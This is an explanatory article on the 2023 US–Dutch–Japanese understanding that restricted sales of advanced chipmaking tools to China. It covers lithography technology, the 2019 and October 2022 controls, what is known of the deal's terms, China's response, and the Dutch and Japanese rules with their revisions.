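# The January 2023 US–Netherlands–Japan deal restricting chipmaking-tool sales to China

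## The tools and the US rules before the deal

In late January 2023, after talks in Washington, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly agreed to restrict sales to China of advanced chipmaking tools, the machines that factories use to make chips on silicon wafers. The United States had imposed its own restrictions on 7 October 2022 to slow China's progress in military computing and artificial intelligence. It wanted the other two countries to join because Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that American companies do not. None of the three governments published the terms, so outsiders have had to infer them from press reports, official hints and the national rules that followed. According to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an early analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, some officials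 preferred the word "understanding" to "deal" because details were still open. Much depends on the difference between two generations of one machine, the lithography scanner.

### How a factory prints a chip

A modern chip has up to 100 patterned layers, according to *How microchips are made* by ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography. Factories build each layer in roughly the same cycle, described in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023). A deposition tool lays a thin film on the wafer, and another machine coats the film with resist, a light-sensitive chemical. The lithography scanner then shines light through a patterned plate, and its optics shrink the image onto the resist. A developer washes away the exposed resist, and an etching tool cuts the pattern into the film underneath.

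Lithography largely decides how small the features can be. ASML gives the governing formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k covers everything else about the process and has a physical minimum of 0.25 in a single exposure. To print finer lines, a factory therefore needs shorter-wavelength light, better optics or a process with a lower k.

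The older family of scanners uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and the best of them work at a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm). With air between lens and wafer, the aperture cannot exceed 1. A layer of water raises it to 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, and scanners that use one are called immersion DUV scanners. The theoretical limit on resolution is then 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* comes close, with a resolution of 38 nm, which implies a k of about 0.27.

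Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, about fourteen times shorter. Nearly all materials absorb this light, so the scanner must use mirrors in a vacuum to direct it, and the aperture of the standard machines is only 0.33. The shorter wavelength more than makes up for the small aperture. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 10 nm, and about 6 nm for the newest model with an aperture of 0.55, though features made in production are somewhat larger. ASML is the only company that makes EUV scanners, and each costs more than $150 million, according to Evertiq's *Zooming in on the machine that prints microchips* (2025).

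### Reaching 7 nm without EUV

Chipmakers call each manufacturing generation a node, and the "7 nm" in a node's name no longer measures any particular part of the chip. At the 7 nm node, the fine metal wiring repeats every 36 to 40 nm, according to *EUV lithography weighing the options for future logic and memory applications*, from the Belgian research centre imec. Half of each repeat is line and half is gap, so the lines are 18 to 20 nm wide. The narrowest lines that a single immersion exposure can print are about 38 nm wide, roughly twice that width.

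Multiple patterning lets a factory without EUV make lines closer together than its scanner can print in one exposure. In the simplest form, the factory prints and etches one set of lines, then does the same for a second set in the spaces between them. A more elaborate method needs only one exposure for the lines themselves. The factory prints a set of lines, coats their sides with a thin spacer, and removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each. Repeating the spacer steps produces four walls for each original line. *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL* describes imec's use of this quadruple version, starting from lines printed by an older immersion scanner. A factory without EUV therefore relies more on its deposition and etching tools.

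Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Lithography Choices*, written around 2016, reported that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC planned to use only immersion lithography and multiple patterning at 7 nm, and to wait until 5 nm to use EUV. ASML and Japan's Nikon were already shipping immersion scanners for this purpose. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, later used the same method.

Multiple patterning is expensive. According to ASML figures reported by Semiconductor Engineering, a 7 nm process needs 34 lithography steps with immersion and 9 with EUV. *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*, an article in a photonics trade magazine, gives a smaller difference of up to twice as many exposures in total. The two figures probably count different things, since a chip also has many coarse layers that need only one exposure with either method. Each extra step takes time and adds another chance of a defect,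 which lowers the yield, the share of working chips on a wafer. When spacers are used for quadruple patterning, three separate dimensions also have to come out identical, or the transistors vary.

Overlay is the accuracy with which a scanner aligns one exposure with another. If the second set of lines lands a few nanometres off, some gaps close up and others widen. According to AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV*, ASML worked with an overlay limit of 3.5 nm on the finished 7 nm product, of which the scanner could account for up to 2.5 nm. At 5 nm the limits tightened to 2.4 and 1.9 nm. The NXT:1980D, a cheaper immersion model, already met the 7 nm requirement. Raaijmakers (2021), in the Dutch trade magazine *Bits & Chips*, reported that the overlay error of ASML's immersion line fell from 3 nm in 2010 to 1.4 nm in the NXT:2000i and 1 nm in the NXT:2050i.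 Manufacturers quote overlay in more than one way, so such figures are only roughly comparable, but regulators later used them to distinguish between scanner models.

AI chips need these nodes because the chips do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A finer node fits more transistors into the same area and uses less energy per operation. An older node can do the same arithmetic, but it needs more silicon and electricity, which becomes expensive across thousands of chips. CSIS quotes a 2021 judgment by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that nodes at or below 16 nm are the most useful for advanced AI.

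### Who makes the tools

| Company | Country | Main chipmaking tools |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography scanners, including all EUV scanners |
| ASM International | Netherlands | Deposition, especially one atomic layer at a time |
| Nikon | Japan | Lithography scanners, including immersion DUV |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Resist coating and developing, etching, deposition |
| Screen | Japan | Wafer cleaning |
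| Lasertec | Japan | Inspection of the pattern plates for EUV |
| Applied Materials | United States | Deposition, etching and several other steps |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching and deposition |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and measurement |

The six largest toolmakers by revenue all come from these three countries, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*: the three American firms above, ASML, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, a Japanese maker of test equipment. American companies lead in deposition, etching and process control but have almost no share of the market for lithography machines, which project patterns onto wafers. The Netherlands and Japan together had more than 99% of that market in 2019, by CSIS's figures.

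Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* lists ASML, Nikon and Canon as the only companies able to make lithography machines, though a Chinese firm, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, also markets some older types. CSIS judged that its products were more than fifteen years behind the Dutch and Japanese ones and that its best machine was still a prototype.

Japan's position is less visible but also strong. Wafers need a coat of resist before they enter any scanner, including Dutch ones. According to *Semiconductor Equipment*, an online guide from The Machine Behind AI, Tokyo Electron has 91% of the coating and developing market, and Lasertec has a near-monopoly in its niche. Both claims are second-hand, though CSIS also calls Japan dominant in resist processing.

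### The Dutch refusal of 2019

The Netherlands had stopped EUV sales to China well before 2022. EUV scanners were already on the shared control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group of about 40 states, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to export one. In 2018 it received a licence for a Chinese customer, which press reports named as SMIC.

Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, from January 2020, describes what happened next, largely from unnamed sources. American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. US law let them demand a licence for many foreign-made goods bound for China if American components made up more than 25% of the value, but a Commerce Department audit found that the EUV scanner was below that threshold. They then tried to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale, and officials from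 the two countries held at least four rounds of talks. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June 2019, and during a White House visit on 18 July Rutte received an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology.

A public Dutch database showed that the licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, and that no new one followed in the eight weeks when a renewal would normally come. The licence had lapsed before Rutte reached the White House, though CSIS later described this as a cancellation. The Dutch government declined to replace it and would not discuss its reasons. ASML went on shipping older scanners to China and expected its sales there to grow.

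In December 2020 the US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American suppliers may not freely sell to. The ban on sales to SMIC covered items "uniquely required" for nodes of 10 nm and below. Many chipmaking tools serve several nodes, so the ban left out much of the equipment.

### The October 2022 rules

The October 2022 rules went much further. Their text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022); the bureau is the Commerce Department office that administers US export controls. One part restricted sales to China of finished AI chips above a set performance, equivalent to 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second combined with very fast connections to other chips. A country that cannot buy such chips has to make them, and another part of the rules aimed to prevent that. It treats a factory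 in China as advanced if it makes any of the following:

- logic chips, such as processors, at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the wafer instead of lying flat
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more

The rules also added a list control, which requires a licence for any item that fits a technical description, whoever the buyer in China is. The list covers eleven kinds of deposition tool and no lithography scanners. Most of the tools deposit the metals that form a chip's smallest contacts and wires. One entry covers machines that can fill an opening with tungsten or cobalt without leaving a void, where the opening is narrower than 40 nm and more than five times as deep as it is wide. According to CSIS, the US chose these tools because they were American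 and had no foreign substitutes.

The end-use control covers far more goods. It requires a licence for any item under US export jurisdiction if the exporter knows that it will be used to develop or make chips at an advanced factory. Exporters who do not know what a Chinese factory makes also need a licence to send it chipmaking tools, materials, software or technology, as do exporters who supply parts to China's own toolmakers. CSIS gives the example of SMIC, whose 14 nm plants lost access to all American tools, while its 28 nm plants could still buy general-purpose ones, though not the eleven on the list. Enforcing this distinction between a company's factories depends on how much exporters know about what each one makes.

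The bureau applies a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned factories, refusing applications unless there is a special reason to grant them. It reviews applications for foreign-owned factories in China case by case if the owner is headquartered in the United States or a listed partner country. TSMC and the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix obtained one-year permissions, according to CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*.

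From 12 October, the rules also required "US persons", including citizens, permanent residents and companies, to get a licence to ship, help to ship or service even wholly foreign tools for an advanced Chinese factory. This requirement did not apply to a Dutch engineer servicing a Dutch scanner. ASML reportedly told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rules. At least 43 senior executives with US citizenship were working in Chinese chip firms at the time.

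### Why Washington moved alone, and what it could not reach

The idea of coordinating export controls with allies predated the US rules. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified lithography tools as a key constraint on China's chipmaking and noted that only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential ones. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, argued that China could build state-of-the-art chip factories only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept supplying them. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged Washington to align its export licensing with both countries so that licenses for EUV and immersion scanners would presumptively be denied.

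Talks with allies earlier in 2022 had reportedly been inconclusive. American officials admitted in October that they had no commitments from other governments, and that the controls would become less effective over time if no one else joined. CSIS analysts think Washington went ahead anyway because Chinese chipmakers were rushing to buy tools before controls arrived, and because it wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it had avoided itself. Analysts also think a long negotiation would have given Beijing time to try to divide the allies.

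One danger was backfilling, in which a supplier in another country sells a customer what American firms no longer may. Companies warned that Chinese buyers would "revise their shopping lists". Backfilling could begin at once for general-purpose tools, since Japanese firms already competed in etching and deposition. It would take longer for the eleven listed tools. Dutch and Japanese companies had found it unattractive to spend billions of dollars challenging the American leaders, but a Chinese market without American competitors might have made the investment worthwhile. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. It does not show how it reached the shorter figure, which looks optimistic for product lines that did not yet exist. The argument does not depend on that figure, because American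 firms would still have lost revenue and gained stronger rivals while China's factories carried on.

In 2021 Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, predicted that export controls would push China to make everything itself within fifteen years, destroying the Western suppliers' market. CSIS answers that China was already on that course. A 2015 government roadmap called for domestically made immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV scanners before 2030. Wennink may still be right about incentives, since CSIS also finds that the controls strengthened China's wish to replace foreign tools.

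Washington had fewer options for restricting lithography tools. No US company made scanners that it could withhold, and the 2019 audit had shown that US law gave it little control over Dutch ones. The Netherlands was already refusing EUV licences, but the Wassenaar list did not cover immersion scanners. In October 2022 ASML and Nikon could still sell China immersion scanners of the type TSMC had planned to use to make its 7 nm chips.

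## The January 2023 talks, the undisclosed terms and China's reaction

American officials had been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments for months before October 2022. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former US officials, describes both governments as initially reluctant. The Americans argued in part that US firms would take losses first. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, called the October rules "a down payment" that proved the United States "had skin in the game". Benson's *Bargaining Chips*, an article in The Diplomat magazine, reports that Lam Research alone expected to lose roughly $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023.

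### What the allies stood to lose

Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch foreign trade minister, said the Netherlands "does not want to copy the American measures". Micky Adriaansens, the economics minister, wanted something substantial in return for new restrictions, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Reuters reported that ASML was selling China about €2.2 billion of equipment a year. The American rules had also begun to hurt ASM International, which said they would affect 40% of its sales in China. China provided 16% of the company's revenue, so about 6% of its total revenue was at risk.

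Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive, thought new controls would do little for security because China could already get the chips it needed for military uses. He also felt that ASML had already made a sacrifice. After the Dutch government stopped EUV sales to China in 2019, he said, American companies took the business. No American company makes scanners, so he may have meant the American deposition and etching tools that Chinese factories kept buying.

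Dutch officials also remembered how Washington had pressured them in 2019. According to CEPA, a senior American official warned Dutch diplomats that "good allies" would not supply China with advanced chipmaking machines, and hinted that Washington could cut off American parts. Baazil and Koc (2025), in *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world"), write that Prime Minister Mark Rutte heard the same threat at the White House that July. The American parts included a laser that only Cymer, in San Diego, makes.

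Washington could still apply pressure in 2022 through its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims control over some foreign-made goods produced with US technology. Swanson (2023) explains in the New York Times report *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* that the October rules used this power for advanced chips but not for chipmaking tools. According to CEPA, American officials threatened to extend it to tools if allies held out.

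The Japanese government was quieter. It asked companies which restrictions they could accept and waited to see what the European Union and South Korea would do. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Tokyo mainly wanted to keep China from developing AI for military use, but he also summed up its position as "we can accept this loss but we cannot accept conflict with the United States". GZERO Media's *Biden enlists Japan & Netherlands to fight US-China chips war* gives the same two motives for both allies, a shared view of China as a threat and exposure to American pressure. It is hard to tell how much each motive mattered.

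The Dutch and Japanese governments feared that foreign competitors would take any sales their companies gave up in China, just as American firms feared losing sales to Dutch and Japanese ones. The Dutch also had to consider their neighbours, since two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, supply crucial parts for ASML's scanners. Rutte opened talks with the German and French governments about a common approach.

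### From the White House visits to 27 January

In December 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, confirmed that he was consulting Japan and the Netherlands. Bloomberg was already reporting an agreement in principle, according to Reuters' *U.S. consulted with Japan, Netherlands on chip curbs to China*. Biden then received Japanese Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on 13 January and Rutte on 17 January. A person familiar with American thinking had said the visits would not produce "immediate" pledges, according to Alper's *U.S. talks with Japanese, Dutch* (2023). After his visit, Rutte reported only "gradual progress".

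Sullivan led the talks that followed. That month he separately hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts at Blair House, the US government's guest house. His gift to them was a piece of white cloth with three joined arrows sewn onto it, which referred to a Japanese parable about being stronger as a group.

The last round of talks ended in Washington on Friday 27 January. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, said that Sullivan had led several days of discussions. *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China* (Durbin and Madhani, 2023), an Associated Press report, quotes Kirby as saying they covered the "safety and security of emerging technologies", aid to Ukraine and other issues. Kirby would not say whether there was a deal. He left it to Japan and the Netherlands to describe the outcome, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、米日オランダ合意 中国包囲網で協力* (2023).

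The same day, Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported an agreement, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. The New York Times, the Associated Press and Reuters soon confirmed it, also citing unnamed sources. Some of these outlets may have spoken to the same people, but no government denied the reports.

### The evidence on the terms

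Officials said very little on the record. Rutte told reporters on 27 January that the talks had gone on for a long time and that any result might not be "very visible". Reuters' *Dutch PM Rutte* (2023) also reports that he described the aims as keeping a technological lead, keeping the best technology out of certain defence systems, and avoiding damage to supply lines. Biden said that "a lot of it is private". On 31 January, Don Graves, the deputy commerce secretary, came closest to confirming the agreement. *U.S. official acknowledges Japan, Netherlands deal to curb chipmaking exports to China* (Alper and Shepardson, 2023) quotes him as saying, "We can't talk about the deal right now." His remark is good evidence that a deal existed, but it doesn't reveal the terms.

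ASML (2023) was more specific, announcing on 28 January that governments had taken steps towards an agreement on advanced chipmaking technology, "including but not limited to advanced lithography tools". That wording suggests that the talks also covered other kinds of tool. But the company described its account only as its "understanding", and told the Associated Press a day later that it knew no details. ASML wrote in its February annual report that the terms "remain confidential for now", according to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Discloses Potential Export Violations, Not Expecting Dutch Controls for 'Months'*. ASML expected the governments to take many months to write the rules, and it left its 2023 sales forecast unchanged.

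The first details of which machines the deal covered came from unnamed sources. Bloomberg's sources said that the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling China "at least some" immersion scanners, and that Japan would set similar limits on Nikon. A person familiar with the terms told the New York Times that they included at least some restrictions on DUV equipment. These reports did not name any models or give technical thresholds. It was also unclear how far the agreement went beyond scanners. In *How US-Japan-Netherlands agreement on chip export restrictions may play out in China*, a South China Morning Post explainer, Che listed two open questions: whether the agreement covered tools for older nodes, and whether it covered high-end resists, a market that Japanese suppliers dominate.

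CSIS's own sources confirmed two terms. The Netherlands and Japan would restrict exports of advanced lithography equipment and prevent backfilling of the tools that American firms could no longer sell. The second term fits ASML's phrase "not limited to".

CSIS inferred the rest in its analysis of March 2023. It assumed that Washington had asked its allies to pursue the same goals as the October rules, and then worked through the types of lithography to see where the line would fall. The Dutch government was already refusing EUV licences. The oldest type, which dates from the 1980s, is useless for advanced chips. That left three kinds of DUV scanner: immersion, "dry" scanners that use the same 193 nm light without water, and older ones that use 248 nm light. CSIS chose immersion for several reasons:

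- The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had drawn the line there in its 2021 recommendation.
- China's Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment was already marketing the two less advanced kinds, so a ban on those would be easier to replace.
- Other European countries would find a line at immersion easier to accept, because most Chinese factories make older chips.

This is a reasonable argument about what Washington wanted, but weaker evidence of what it got. CSIS concluded that the deal probably covered immersion scanners generally, whereas Bloomberg's sources mentioned only "some". Bloomberg's version looks closer to what followed. In March 2023 Schreinemacher wrote to parliament that the Netherlands would restrict "the most advanced" immersion tools (DutchNews.nl, 2023). The difference matters because a cheaper ASML immersion model was already accurate enough for 7 nm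 chips. CSIS also thought the deal probably covered components for lithography machines, and possibly consulting services and some materials and chemicals, though it called the consulting claim speculative.

After the January talks, the three governments disagreed over which companies and tools the restrictions should cover and whether Dutch and Japanese nationals could service machines in China, according to The Wire China. American rules were stricter on every point. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo became more involved once trade ministers replaced security advisers in the talks, and one person familiar with the negotiations recalled that she was ready to threaten the allies.

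The most detailed claim about the terms appeared almost three years later, in a book by Baazil and Koc, who covered ASML for Bloomberg and spoke to more than a hundred sources on condition of anonymity. One chapter heading refers to a broken gentlemen's agreement and anger in the White House. According to 3DTested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, which relays a Dutch news summary of the book, the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to end DUV sales to China from that September, with a complete stop by January 2024. Until then, ASML was to ship only a limited number of machines it was already contracted to deliver. The book alleges that Wennink sold more than that.

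In its November 2025 *Statement relating to recent book publication*, ASML calls the book highly inaccurate and denies offering to act for any government or knowingly breaking any agreement. The denial does not settle whether governments had agreed on a limit. If they had, the deal had a second, informal part that never appeared in any regulation. The only evidence for such a limit so far is anonymous sources and a second-hand summary. The summary's "DUV" is probably too broad, since the Dutch letter mentioned only the most advanced immersion machines.

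### Why the governments kept it secret

Rutte said on 27 January that the subject was so sensitive his government would communicate "in a very limited way". CSIS thought the allies hoped secrecy would make China less inclined to retaliate, since Beijing had often used trade restrictions to punish other countries. The Biden administration would presumably have liked a signing ceremony, but it respected the allies' wish for secrecy.

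There was also little to publish yet, because neither ally had rules ready and technical discussions were still going on. Some of the changes might never become public. CSIS points out that the Dutch government could move from judging licence applications case by case to a presumption of denial without announcing it. The later regulations would show which tools need a licence, but might not show how often officials intend to grant one.

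### Why the existing rules did not cover immersion scanners

The Netherlands and Japan both belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement and require licences for everything on its list. The list covers a lithography scanner if its light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, or if its "minimum resolvable feature size" is 45 nm or less. Immersion scanners use light of exactly 193 nm, so the first test does not catch them. For the second, governments use the formula for the smallest feature, with k fixed at 0.35:

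immersion: 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50 nm

EUV: 0.35 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 14 nm

An immersion scanner therefore misses the threshold by about 5 nm. This is because the formula's fixed k is higher than in modern practice. ASML lists its immersion scanners' resolution as 38 nm, well under the limit, and any k below about 0.31 would have put them on the list. The formula also does not account for multiple patterning.

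The obvious remedy, changing the number on the Wassenaar list, requires the consent of every member. Russia, a member, had made clear after it was sanctioned for invading Ukraine that it would veto any reform of the list. The European Union was no easy alternative, because its list of controlled lithography equipment follows Wassenaar's and an EU-wide ban needs the agreement of all member states.

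That left national controls, and for the Dutch, CSIS pointed to Article 4 of the EU's export-control regulation. It lets a member state require a licence for unlisted goods that may contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to the missiles that carry them. American officials had justified the October rules partly by citing the use of supercomputers in China's nuclear and missile programmes. CSIS believes they stressed this link partly to remind the Dutch government that it could use Article 4. The cabinet could then act without a vote in parliament, where its majority was thin, but ASML expected that parliament would have to pass new laws.

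Legal obstacles only partly explain the allies' caution. A later survey, CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, found that gaps between allied and American controls also depend on whether governments are willing to act and able to enforce their rules.

### China's response

China began objecting before the deal was reached. In late 2022 President Xi Jinping urged the Dutch to avoid "decoupling", according to Benson. That December China opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO) against the United States alone over the October rules. In January 2023, while the talks were still under way, the foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin said he hoped "the relevant countries" would "do the right thing" and protect the multilateral trade regime, which he said would serve their own long-term interests. He did not name the Netherlands or Japan, the countries Washington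 was trying to persuade.

The Chinese chip industry's trade association responded on 15 February, warning that further controls, "if they materialise", would harm China, the global economy and consumers everywhere. The deal's terms had not been published, so the association had no specific measure to criticise.

China protested more sharply once each ally announced its own rules. Its foreign ministry said in March that it had complained to the Dutch government about Schreinemacher's letter. In early April Foreign Minister Qin Gang criticised Japan's planned restrictions when he met his Japanese counterpart in Beijing. At a WTO meeting that month, China also asked for scrutiny of the reported three-way agreement. This was the Chinese response most directly connected to the January deal, but it was not a formal complaint against either ally.

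On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rules, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips, fibre optics and infrared equipment. Many observers saw retaliation, but Chinese officials said the measure was not aimed at any particular country. The timing makes a connection with the Dutch rules plausible, though Beijing was also in a wider dispute with Washington. The Wire China describes China's mineral restrictions in general as part of a cycle of retaliation that the October 2022 rules set off. The licence requirement covered exports to every country, so its design does not show which government Beijing most wanted to pressure.

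## The Dutch and Japanese rules and their revisions, 2023 to 2026

The Dutch government first officially described the new restrictions on 8 March 2023, in a letter from Liesje Schreinemacher to parliament. In the letter, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), she wrote that talks with international partners had also pointed to a need for further controls, but did not mention China or the United States. She gave three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted military uses, to avoid long-term strategic dependence on others, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. Officials would weigh every licence application against all three.

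Schreinemacher promised to propose the controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but saw little chance of success because Russia could block them. The cabinet would therefore draw up a national list at the same time. The list's legal basis was Article 9 of the EU's export-control regulation, which lets a member state require licences for unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. CSIS had expected the Dutch to use Article 4, which concerns weapons of mass destruction, but was right that the cabinet could act without a vote in parliament, since a ministerial order was enough.

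The third aim fits Article 9 awkwardly, because technological leadership is an economic advantage as well as a security one. The order relies only on public security.

### The Dutch list

The order appeared on 30 June 2023 and took effect on 1 September. Its text is in the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023); the Staatscourant is the Dutch government gazette. The order requires a licence to export any of the following from the Netherlands to a country outside the EU:

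- lithography scanners above a set resolution and accuracy
- pellicles for EUV, the thin membranes that keep dust off the pattern plate, and the equipment to make them
- tools that deposit, one atomic layer at a time, the metals that set the voltage at which a transistor switches
- tools that grow crystalline layers of silicon or silicon-germanium at 685 °C or below
- tools that fill gaps less than 25 nm wide between metal wires with insulating material, leaving no voids
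- specially designed parts and software for these items, and the technology needed to make or use them

Two numbers determine which DUV scanners need a licence. The first is a resolution of 45 nm or less, the same figure as on the Wassenaar list. But the Dutch formula sets k at 0.25, where Wassenaar's uses 0.35. The lower k brings every modern immersion scanner under the limit, at about 36 nm, while dry scanners stay outside it:

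dry, at the theoretical limit: 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1 ≈ 48 nm

The second number is an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, measured when the same machine prints both layers. This threshold separates ASML's newer immersion scanners from its older ones. ASML said in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) that the order applied only to the NXT:2000i and later immersion models. The trade press had put the NXT:2000i's overlay at 1.4 nm, just within the controlled range. The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i fell outside it, so ASML could go on selling them to China without a Dutch licence, even though the 1980 series was already accurate enough for 7 nm chips.

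Mayer Brown's *The Netherlands Publishes New Export Control Rules for Production Equipment for Semiconductors* (2023) points out that the order's item codes do not appear in the EU regulation. The codes also skip numbers, for example from d.12 to d.19. The Dutch may have taken their entries from a longer list that the three governments had drafted together, though this is a guess based only on the numbering.

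Officials expected 24 licence applications at the start and about 20 a year after that. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* calls the policy "country-neutral", so a scanner for Taiwan needs the same kind of licence as one for Shanghai. ASML said that officials would decide each application case by case, but the order does not show how often they would refuse a licence for Shanghai.

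### Japan's 23 items

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issued its rule on 23 May 2023, and it took effect on 23 July, before the Dutch one. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, sorts the 23 new items by process step:

| Process step | Items |
|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 |
| Lithography | 4 |
| Cleaning | 3 |
| Etching | 3 |
| Annealing (heat treatment) | 1 |
| Inspection | 1 |

Japan's list is broader than the Dutch one because its companies make tools for more of these steps. The Dutch list mainly covers the types of tools that ASML and ASM International specialise in.

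The rule applies to every destination, as CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* notes, although press reports described it as aimed at China. Its effect on China comes from the type of licence exporters can get. Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* explains that METI normally judges each transaction separately but gives companies with good internal controls "bulk" licences that cover many transactions. Exporters can use a general bulk licence for destinations such as the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan, but for China they need a specific bulk licence, which covers only repeat business with the same customer.

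A Japanese toolmaker that wants to sell to a new Chinese factory must apply for an individual licence. METI can ask for the contract, drawings of the plant and a certificate stating how the buyer will use the tool. This lets officials stop a sale to an advanced factory, even though the rule does not mention China. Japan's government also said it was not aligning with the American measures. According to CSIS, Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial to licence applications.

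### Where the allied rules were narrower

The Netherlands and Japan adopted only lists of controlled items, whereas the United States had combined such a list with controls on end use, foreign-made goods and what its own citizens may do.

| | United States, October 2022 | Netherlands, 2023 | Japan, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed tools | Licence for China | Licence for all countries outside the EU | Licence for all countries, with easier terms for some |
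| Unlisted tools for advanced chip factories | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| Re-export from another country | Controlled in many cases | No general control | No control |
| Citizens who help advanced Chinese factories | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| Unlisted parts for Chinese toolmakers | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories | Case by case | Case by case |

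The second row matters most for backfilling. SMIC's 14 nm plants could no longer buy American tools, but Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell them any tool their own governments had not listed. Both countries have end-use controls, but CSIS found that these apply to weapons of mass destruction and certain military purposes, not to chipmaking as such.

The rules on servicing also differed. Dutch engineers still needed no personal licence to repair ASML scanners at advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government gained some control over repairs to the newest scanners, because its list included specially designed parts and the technology needed to use them. It had no such control over repairs to the 1980i. According to Hogan Lovells, Japanese law does not cover Japanese citizens who live abroad and work in another country's chip industry.

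Kevin Wolf, a former senior US export-control official, had predicted most of these gaps in Senate testimony in February 2023, before either ally published its rule. He said the deal would bring no controls on Dutch or Japanese citizens, no counterpart to the Entity List and no specific controls on supplies to China's toolmakers. Dutch and Japanese companies could therefore keep exporting goods and services that their American competitors could not.

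CSIS warns that companies can get around a list control that covers only exports from the country imposing it. After Japan required individual licences for certain chemicals sold to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms moved production to subsidiaries there. That precedent is only partly relevant to chipmaking tools, because a chemical plant is much easier to duplicate abroad than ASML's assembly line, with its specialised suppliers in Germany and the United States. The risk of evasion is greater for simpler tools and spare parts.

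In March 2023, CSIS correctly inferred that the allies would draw the line within immersion lithography, control parts, and restrict more than scanners. Japan's list has eleven deposition entries, the same number as the American list. This fits the reported promise to prevent backfilling of those tools, though the entries may not correspond exactly. CSIS had expected controls on immersion scanners generally, but the Dutch exempted the older ones. It had also thought the controls might cover consulting services and some materials. Neither government restricted consulting as such, and the EUV pellicle was the only material on the Dutch list. Japan's 23 items did not include the resists in which it is dominant.

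The allies may have refused some of the omitted restrictions in January, and Washington may never have pressed for others. The published rules are not enough to tell which. They do show that legal obstacles were not the main reason the older scanners were exempt, since the Dutch could have set a higher overlay threshold under the same article.

### The revisions of 2023 to 2025

On 17 October 2023 the US Commerce Department extended its own controls to the scanners that the Dutch had left out. It added an entry for immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, a range that includes the 1970i and 1980i. It also changed the calculation that had frustrated American officials in 2019. For scanners in the new range going to a factory that made advanced chips, the department lowered the threshold for American content from 25% to zero, so a single American part was enough to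 bring a machine under US controls.

ASML then needed an American licence to ship a 1980i to an advanced Chinese factory, but not to one that made only older chips. The US government was now deciding whether to allow exports of a Dutch machine that the Dutch government did not restrict. However, the Commerce Department's zero threshold would not apply if the exporting country put the same scanners on its own control list.

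In the same revision, the department exempted Americans from the licence requirement for supporting advanced Chinese factories if they worked for firms based in close partner countries, including the Netherlands and Japan.

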